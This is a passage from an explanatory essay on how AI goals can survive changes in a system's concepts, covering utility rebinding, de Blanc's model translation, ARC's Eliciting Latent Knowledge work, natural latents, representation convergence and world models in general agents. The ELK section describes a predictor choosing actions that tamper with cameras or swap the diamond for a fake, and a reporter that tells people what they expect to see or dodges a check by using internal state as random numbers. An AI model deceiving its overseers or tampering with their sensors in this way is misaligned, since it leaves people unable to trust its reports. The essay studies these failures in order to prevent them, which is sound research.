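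Such failures can also happen without new physics. A practical system would describe the world at several levels, reasoning about wings to design an aeroplane and about atoms to do chemistry. According to Arbital, such a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. The warehouse system might similarly switch from modelling separate cartons to modelling whole pallets, without anyone learning anything new about damp. A goal about cartons would then have nothing to apply to.

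One commenter under the article argued that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, because nobody would write "diamond" by hand into a real system's model of physics. The commenter's view was that a real system would learn what the word refers to, and could use the same learning method again after its model of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, and language models are evidence for it, since they can discuss quarks and still use the word "diamond" correctly. But the learning method then has to give the right answer in cases that the original examples didn't settle.

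### Rebinding the goal

Arbital uses the term *utility rebinding* for redefining the terms of a utility function so that it applies to a new model. If a sensible agent with the goal of making diamonds discovered the nucleus, it would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital offers no formula that would produce this behaviour and says nobody had even a candidate.

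Common sense also soon fails to settle what counts as a diamond. Almost 99% of natural carbon atoms have six neutrons, but a tiny trace, known as carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The original goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because whoever wrote it didn't know about neutrons.

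The answer could change what the agent does. Suppose it decides that only atoms with six neutrons are really carbon. An atom in an ordinary diamond then counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 95%. The agent therefore has a reason to take existing diamonds apart and purify them. If it decides that only the number of protons matters, it has no such reason. The agent can't learn which definition to use from further experiments, because the choice depends on why somebody wanted diamonds.

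Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to apply the word "person" to whole minds. Once they know that minds have parts, they can see that chimpanzees have some of those parts but have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts implicitly decides how much chimpanzees matter.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, learning what something is made of shouldn't change how much you value it. Someone who values subjective experience should go on valuing it after discovering that people are made of parts. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds should go on valuing them after it discovers the nucleus. The rule is less helpful for deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because an agent could follow either definition and still say that it values carbon.

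Arbital also suggests some ways for an agent to find diamonds again after its model of the world changes. The designers could write a program that looks for anything that fits a description, such as a thing bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and run it again whenever the model changes. They could also have the agent look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several candidates fit, the agent could ask its programmers. But "programmer" is also a concept in the agent's model, so the agent has to be able to find it in the new model too. Asking works best if the model changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

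Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Some conceptual changes affect how detailed a model is. These may be easy to handle if the new theory neatly explains the old one, and very hard if the two theories share no terms. Other changes affect the context. Pointing a finger, for example, may be harmless in one culture and a serious insult in another, although a description of the gesture would be equally detailed in both.

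### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc gave a procedure for a simple version of the first kind of change. It starts with an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite list of hidden states. The tables Tˣ give the probability of moving from one state to another after each action *x*, and the table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

The procedure searches for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones, and a second map, φ⁻¹, in the other direction. Either map can be uncertain, so a new state might correspond to one old state with 60% probability and to another with 40%. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by probability.

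With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get what the new model would have predicted directly. The same should hold in reverse:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ  and  φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

The maps should also preserve the sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A program then adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

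In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The first two columns of the table below give the best map from ten runs of the program. The third gives the translated value of de Blanc's goal, and the last gives the translated value, under the same map, of a different goal, standing on old square 3.

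| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (about 50%) or 3 (about 50%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The goal of reaching square 3 is harder to carry over. In the old corridor, square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, and the map gives more weight to the one that is one step from the right end. If the designers chose square 3 because a charging point stands two steps from the left end, the agent will now stop in the wrong place. As in the carbon-14 problem, the procedure compares the behaviour of the two models, and that behaviour contains no information about why the designers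 chose that square.

The procedure can also carry an old mistake into a better model. Suppose the warehouse system's old model had two states, dry and damp, and its new model adds a third for wet stock sealed in plastic. Sealed wet stock gives the same sensor readings as dry stock, so the map that best preserves the readings will translate "sealed and wet" as "dry". The system will then give this stock full value, even though its new model has a separate state for it.

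De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the program sometimes settled on worse maps. De Blanc also leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. Modern neural networks also don't come with a list of states for the method to match.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* asserts that one very general ontology is correct and translates the others into it. Designers then don't have to invent a new translation for every pair of models, but they still have to express what they care about in the chosen ontology.

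### Asking the model

If designers can't find a model's concept of a diamond, perhaps they can train the model to answer questions about diamonds. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this idea by imagining the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A *predictor* receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

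A predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somehow. ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

Two different reporters could do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether any point in the vault contains the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree as long as the person's conclusion would be correct. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of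 the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

Christiano and colleagues used a game to look for a training method that would favour the translator. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it might fail |
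|---|---|---|
| Have the person who tampers with the camera label the footage | That person knows about tricks an observer would miss | A simulator could imitate a more careful observer |
| Use AI to improve people's understanding, then have them label harder cases | People could recognise subtler tampering | Training may find knowledge that would take far more computation to explain to people |
| Prefer simpler reporters | The translator doesn't need a model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while human reasoning stays the same |
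| Prefer faster reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating human reasoning might not take much work |

Christiano and colleagues also considered having people adopt the best model that a computer search could find. But that model might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People would be in the same position as AIXI's designers, with excellent predictions but no idea which part of the model represented the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worried less about a neat change from atoms to strings than about a messy model with parts that people wouldn't recognise as concepts.

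The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a prize for new proposals. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator mostly ignores that state. A dishonest reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for training on perfectly correct feedback and a harsher result for imperfect feedback. If the evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally in all conditions will imitate the evaluators. Both theorems assume that people and the AI use the same variables, so they show that honesty is hard to guarantee even when translation isn't needed. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if the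 question used a concept that matched nothing in the AI's model.

### Where the research stands

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards a solution, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Nobody had a general solution in 2026.

The Alignment Research Center has changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example, but tries to detect when the model has an unusual reason for predicting that the diamond will look safe. This could catch tampering even without a complete translation of the model's concepts.

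Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to predict how a network will act in new conditions. The plan depends on every pattern in a computation having a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and on the explanation not being much harder to find than the pattern, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

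Other researchers study language models, which already use human words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) creates three families of models that keep secrets and tests whether an auditor can extract them, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The researchers planted the secrets, so they can tell whether a method has worked. The vault problem is harder because nobody in that example knows the answer.

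*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a model's internal activity in ordinary language without people labelling that activity first. An autoencoder compresses information into a form from which it can rebuild the original, and here the compressed form is text. Successful rebuilding is evidence that the text contains the right information, but weaker evidence that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

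*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under many levels of oversight and indicates which level applies. Users then ask the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could learn to imitate a slightly better-informed person instead.

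Bengio and colleagues propose asking their predictor about hidden variables in the form it uses for facts, not the form it uses for people's claims. They would also penalise it for giving inconsistent probabilities to related statements. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The method covers only beliefs that the system can put into words, so a concept with no human name could still affect its predictions without appearing in any answer.

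### Would a general solution prove too much?

There is also an argument that researchers should not expect a fully automatic solution based on limited data. Suppose somebody invents a method that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases, correctly labelled by people, and produces a reporter. The argument asks only two things of the reporter:

1. *Safety.* It never says "yes, the diamond is in the vault" when the diamond isn't there. It may say "no" when the diamond is there.
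2. *Generalisation.* It says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every "yes" is correct, so people can add the new case to the labelled set and run the method again. Suppose the diamond is safe in 1,000 possible cases, and people can recognise 600 of them. If they can always find a predictor with the information needed for another case, they will cover the other 400 in at most 400 rounds. Together, the reporters would then answer every case correctly.

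According to the argument, extending a concept to unfamiliar situations requires knowing what people value, but the original labels recorded only simple facts. A surgical robot might, for example, turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth, yet all its organs would work, and an owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would call it healthy. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original, and rotating a dog does it no harm. To tell which changes matter, a method needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. The designers could add a special rule about mirror images, but there would always be another change they hadn't thought of.

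One reply is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, so that the planner could avoid them and choose a plan that leaves the dog the right way round. But the reporter still has to recognise the strange cases, and the owner would have seen nothing strange about this one.

A stronger reply is that the argument shifts from questions that have objective answers to questions whose meaning depends on people's values. If the second kind is excluded from the start, the final reporters can answer many factual questions about vaults but none that depend on values. If it is included, there is little reason to assume that a suitable predictor would always be available. Many of the cases that worry ARC also have clear answers, such as when a thief has taken the diamond and people can't see that it is gone.

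The process might also stop early, for example after covering only the logical consequences of the labelled cases. This would break the generalisation requirement but could still be very useful. If there are infinitely many cases, the process might add new ones forever without covering them all.

The safety requirement is also extremely strict. If each round had a 1% chance of accepting a false case, the chance of getting through 400 rounds without a mistake would be about 2%. An imperfect method could therefore be useful once, even if repeating it would not produce an oracle. The argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can automatically extend every human concept from a narrow set of examples, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could learn to report a stolen diamond.

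### Fixed and learned task models

A goal defined over a fixed task model avoids the problem of changing concepts. A chess board always has the same 64 squares, and Lean's rules don't change in the middle of a proof. But such a system can't improve the concepts in its goal. If oncologists learn that a few cells in a tumour can regrow it after treatment, the drug search will still count them like any other cancer cells. People have to notice the problem, add the new kind of cell to the model and decide how much it should count.

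In other words, people do the rebinding by hand. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that programmers usually avoided ontology identification this way because stepping in themselves was easier than building a system that could manage alone. Another advantage is that the people revising the goal know why they wanted it. But the system's goal can use better concepts only as fast as people can supply them.

A task goal loses this protection if the system learns its own model of the task. Suppose programmers train a network on data about cells, find a pattern in its internal activity that tracks the fraction of healthy cells spared, and use that pattern as the score. After more training, the same pattern may track something else, or the network may have split "healthy" into several categories. The programmers then have the same problem as the designers of the diamond maximiser, even though the network still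 models only cells.

Programmers are probably better able to solve this problem when the system's task is narrow, because there are fewer concepts to translate. They can also check some cells under a microscope, label them again and find the new pattern. But this depends on having reliable labels, which even a narrow task can lack. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, for example, nobody could supply the labels in time.

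The robots that plan towards a photograph show another way to keep a goal when the system's concepts change. If engineers replace the encoder, they can feed the same photograph into the new one to get a new target. This works because the format of the picture hasn't changed. De Blanc noted that goals defined over an agent's inputs avoid the crisis for this reason, but rejected them because designers care about the environment, and an input is only a proxy for it.

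## Whether a learned concept corresponds to anything in the world

Engineers can preserve a robot's goal when they change its encoder by saving a photograph of the goal. Good health can't be captured in a photograph, so for a goal like that, designers would have to find the right concept inside the system's model. How hard this is depends on whether different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. If a system has already learned something very close to an oncologist's concept of a healthy cell, she only has to find it and attach a goal to it. Goals about the world would then be easier to specify and more likely to survive a change of model, so task goals would lose much of their advantage. If the system's concepts are unlike anyone else's, people may do better to write small models in terms they understand.

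Philosophers were working on part of this problem long before neural networks existed, when they asked what makes a word or a thought refer to one thing rather than another.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, which tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, yet "water" refers to H₂O when Oscar₁ says it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ does. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't by itself determine what a word means.

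Putnam argued that the word "water" already referred to H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen, because someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means anything that is the same liquid as most of what their community calls water. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

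One objection is that human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars can't be exact duplicates. Putnam also gave an example without a second planet. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

The objection doesn't apply to computer programs. Suppose companies on the two planets train identical networks on identical recordings, and each network has the goal of keeping a reservoir full of water. Every number in the two networks matches. If Putnam is right, one goal is about H₂O and the other is about XYZ, and designers could not tell which is which just by inspecting the networks. They would also need to know where each network's concept came from.

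Putnam's account doesn't settle every case. If the designers of the diamond maximiser defined carbon as whatever is the same stuff as their samples, they would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

### Can a language model refer to anything?

A language model trained only on text has never encountered the physical things that text describes. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying to them. Its replies might be convincing, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

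Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can do better than this. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state *because* it carried that information.

The second condition comes from biology, where the function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts still exist. This condition also explains how a representation can be wrong, since a state can fail to perform its function.

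Text meets the first condition because the people who write it interact with the world. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers reward accurate answers, success depends on facts about the world, so training favours internal states that track those facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough for a learned concept to correspond to something in the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers found patterns in its internal activity that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited these patterns to change a disc from "yours" to "mine",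 the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because few kinds of text follow rules as strict as a game's.

If they are right, a representation can refer to something outside the training task whether or not its designers meant it to. Othello-GPT was scored only on predicting the next move, yet it learned to track the board. A network trained to predict humidity readings might similarly develop an internal state that refers to the damp in actual cartons. That wouldn't by itself give it a goal about the cartons, but designers can't assume that a system's concepts are limited to the task just because it is scored only on the task.

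Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection between representations and things is the right subject but argues that the problem is still unsolved. A commenter on a blog post about the original paper objected that people also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If the conditions are that easy to meet, they may not explain much about meaning. For setting goals, though, there is little harm in saying that a thermostat's reading is about a room's temperature.

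In the post, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn of a more serious difficulty, which is that language models may have "alien" concepts that track real features of the world but divide it up differently from human ones. The system's concepts would then refer to the world, but its designers would have no easy way to use them.

### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth, who wrote about the pointers problem, has since worked with David Lorell on the conditions under which one model's concepts must also appear in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

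- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to work out Λ. For some functions f₁ and f₂, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Such a variable contains everything you can learn about either part from the other, and nothing else. The temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed box is a good example. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading anywhere in the box, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner from the exact motions of those in another.

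The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the system into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Their models can otherwise be completely different. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

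X₁ and X₂ carry information about each other only through Bob's latent. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, the parts share that information, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to recover her latent from either part alone.

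For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. If the first half contains 300 heads, Alice estimates that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. About two times in three, an estimate from the second half will be within three percentage points of hers. If she knew the bias exactly, she could learn nothing more about the second half from the first. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

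Suppose Bob instead describes the coin by its shape and how its weight is distributed. If those variables explain everything the two halves have in common, they must also determine the bias, at least approximately. But Alice can't work backwards from the bias to the shape, because coins of many different shapes can have the same bias.

With only three coin flips, each treated as a separate part, there is no natural latent. The coin's bias doesn't qualify because you can't work it out from a single flip. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the mathematics, shows that no other variable qualifies either. A flip has two possible results, so any useful variable you could recover from the first flip would amount to the result of that flip, which you can't work out from the other two.

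Real cases almost never meet the conditions exactly, but small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. A person who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that a person who knows only the coin's bias has an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

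For AI, the useful case is the one where Alice is a person and Bob is the AI system. If the person's concept is a natural latent, any system that meets the assumptions must have the same information somewhere in its model, however strange the rest of the model is. The concept would also carry over to a new theory, as long as the old theory made correct predictions about the relevant parts.

This is an advance on hoping for a good translation, but the assumptions exclude many cases. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists without showing how to find it, and the translation might be very complicated. It also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, whereas people want capable systems partly because they predict better than people do. Finally, facts are more likely to meet the redundancy condition if they leave evidence in several places. The damp inside one sealed carton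 leaves hardly any evidence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the warehouse system will represent it.

### Learning the word "dog"

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* also gives an informal argument that learners share many concepts in practice. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into dogs and everything else. Picking out the right way from labelled examples alone would take about 2^8,000,000 examples, but people usually need between one and five.

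They must therefore have noticed dogs as a kind of thing before they heard the word, and other people must have noticed nearly the same kind despite meeting different dogs. A single dog may be unusual, for example by having three legs. But a thousand dogs chosen at random give a good summary of dogs in general, and another thousand give almost the same one, so the general properties of dogs behave like the bias of the coin.

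The argument is convincing about people, who have similar brains, eyes and needs. It applies less well to machines, for which researchers have more direct evidence.

### Do neural networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and a language model does the same for each caption. The researchers found each picture's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and its caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language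 models had more neighbours in common with the vision model.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and found that part of the trend was an artefact. On some measures, models that use longer lists of numbers look more similar by chance. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, which raises their scores by chance because researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the comparison and measured how high the scores went without a real relationship.

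After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the data's overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable language models were more similar to vision models in which items they placed close together, but this trend was weaker for how far apart they placed them.

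In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends much beyond broad categories. If a small collection contains only a few cars, both models will pick them as neighbours of another car because nothing else is as similar. In a collection of millions, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

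| Captioned pictures in the collection | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | Overlap of the single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

These figures are for one vision model and one language model. The overlap in the larger collection is still far above chance, and it stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, a very broad neighbourhood. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept agreeing as the collection grew. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions closed the gap between pictures and text.

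This is a harsh test, because captions rarely include the direction a car is facing. It is still good evidence that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Broad categories may be enough for a goal such as putting a cup on a table, but they are much less reassuring if a powerful optimiser will search for the strangest thing that still counts as a cup.

Other studies try to translate directly between models, which is closer to what designers need. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes how Jha and colleagues translated between the internal spaces of different models without pre-matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the idea to people and recovers a shared space from brain recordings without requiring everyone to have seen the same things. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and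 don't extend to large, realistic collections of pictures and text.

Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about the target. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects as unmotivated the further claim that they are converging on an underlying reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), anyone who makes that claim needs an account of what fixes a representation's content, or they may mistake a chance correlation for a representation. The Twin Earth example supports this criticism, because its two reservoir networks would match perfectly and still refer to different liquids.

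The models might also agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. That would weaken the case that the models have discovered the structure of reality, but it might not matter for specifying a goal. Designers need a system's concepts to match people's, and they can use that match whatever caused it. But the match may not last if later systems learn mostly from their own experiments.

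### From trees to what people value

Strong evidence that machines share the concept of a tree would not show that they share the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay by someone studying natural latents, objects that the theory's usual examples are gases, dogs, coins and trees, and that Wentworth and Lorell rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The essay proposes broader test cases, including oranges, a particular ball called Bluey, a pet dog, monogamy and consciousness. It covers only nouns and leaves the mathematics for later, so it identifies a gap in the theory but doesn't show that the theory fails there.

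Commenters suggested cases that look harder, such as chairs. Office chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so the concept of a chair seems to depend on human bodies and purposes. But a machine that never sits down could still need the concept to predict where people will sit, so chairs are a weaker counterexample than they first appear.

Honesty is more troubling. An ant trap tricks ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't see themselves as communicating with ants. One commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might see humans the same way. Its concept of honesty could then match ours in every conversation between equals but not apply to its dealings with us.

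Wentworth's own plan depends on such concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), he hopes to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search towards it. He describes natural latents as a first foothold. They help to identify what information a high-level description should contain, but help much less with how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. How a network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings is even less clear. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole research programme has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

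A commenter argued that the plan won't work because concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind a person has, and may be much less natural for an AI than for humans. The commenter added that what people would come to value after more thought also depends on how their minds work, so wiring today's concepts into an AI wouldn't make its values develop as ours would.

Language models are a partial answer, because learning how people use the word "love" helps a system predict human writing. But the coin example suggests that this might not settle much. If we divided a large population into two random halves and asked everyone what they value, each half would give nearly the same summary. That summary may therefore be close to a natural latent, and a capable system could learn it accurately. It would include the fact that people disagree about assisted dying, and roughly how many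 are on each side, but somebody would still have to decide what the system should do about that disagreement.

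## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

Designers can look for a concept in a system's world model only if the system has such a model. A simple device such as a thermostat doesn't need one, because it can keep a room warm without predicting anything. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that far more intelligent behaviour could work the same way, because the world is its own best model and a robot can keep checking it instead of storing a copy.

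Engineers have built *model-free* agents, which learn what to do in each situation without an explicit model of what will happen next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a model-free agent must represent its environment if it can pursue many different goals over many steps. Anyone who can question such an agent can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices.

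### The agent and its environment

The *environment* in the proof consists of a finite set of states, at least two actions and a table of transition probabilities. Each entry, P_ss′(a), is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees its current state. The environment contains no rewards, because the agent receives its goals separately.

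The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of target states now, at the next step or eventually. A target can also specify the agent's own action. A longer goal is a sequence of targets that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of targets in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten fixed steps or find an engineer and report the fault. That goal has a depth of 10, and a good robot will choose whichever option is more likely to work.

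The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth *n* or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.04 must succeed at least 76.8% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate, P̂, of each transition probability, P. For any depth greater than 1, the error is at most

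|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| True probability | Failure rate | Depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 51 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 201 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2,001 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 201 | 0.010 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it does that well on very long goals. But in the last row, the possible error is as large as the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. For example, a warehouse system could meet the standard with a good model of ordinary drying that leaves out occasional roof leaks.

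### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Suppose one of the warehouse's vents sticks, so that it opens only 70% of the time when the agent pulls its lever. To discover that number, an investigator can have the agent press either a green or a red button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the vent opens at most *k* times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the vent opens more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the vent opens, so it should press the button that goes with the likelier result.

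| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent switches to green when *k* reaches 7. The investigator divides 7 by the ten attempts and gets 0.7. The agent doesn't have to pull the lever, because the investigator needs only its choice of button. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. More attempts would narrow that range.

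The investigator can repeat the process for every transition. The proof uses only questions of this form, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every possible goal of depth *n*.

Competence implies a full model of the world only when an agent is good at many goals. An agent with one fixed goal and no memory amounts to a list of one action for each state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ such lists, so learning which one the agent uses gives at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to determine hundreds of probabilities accurately. A specialised system can therefore be excellent at its one job without containing a full model of its surroundings.

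Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment of that size, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random activity. The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
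| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The possible outcomes of an action have an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.155 is large and an error of 0.031 is fairly small. Longer questions barely reduce the error for the least experienced agents, probably because most of the remaining error comes from what the agents learned.

The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This is encouraging because real agents also have uneven abilities. But these agents learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can recover a model that is already there, and it provides little evidence about model-free agents.

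### Containing a model and using it

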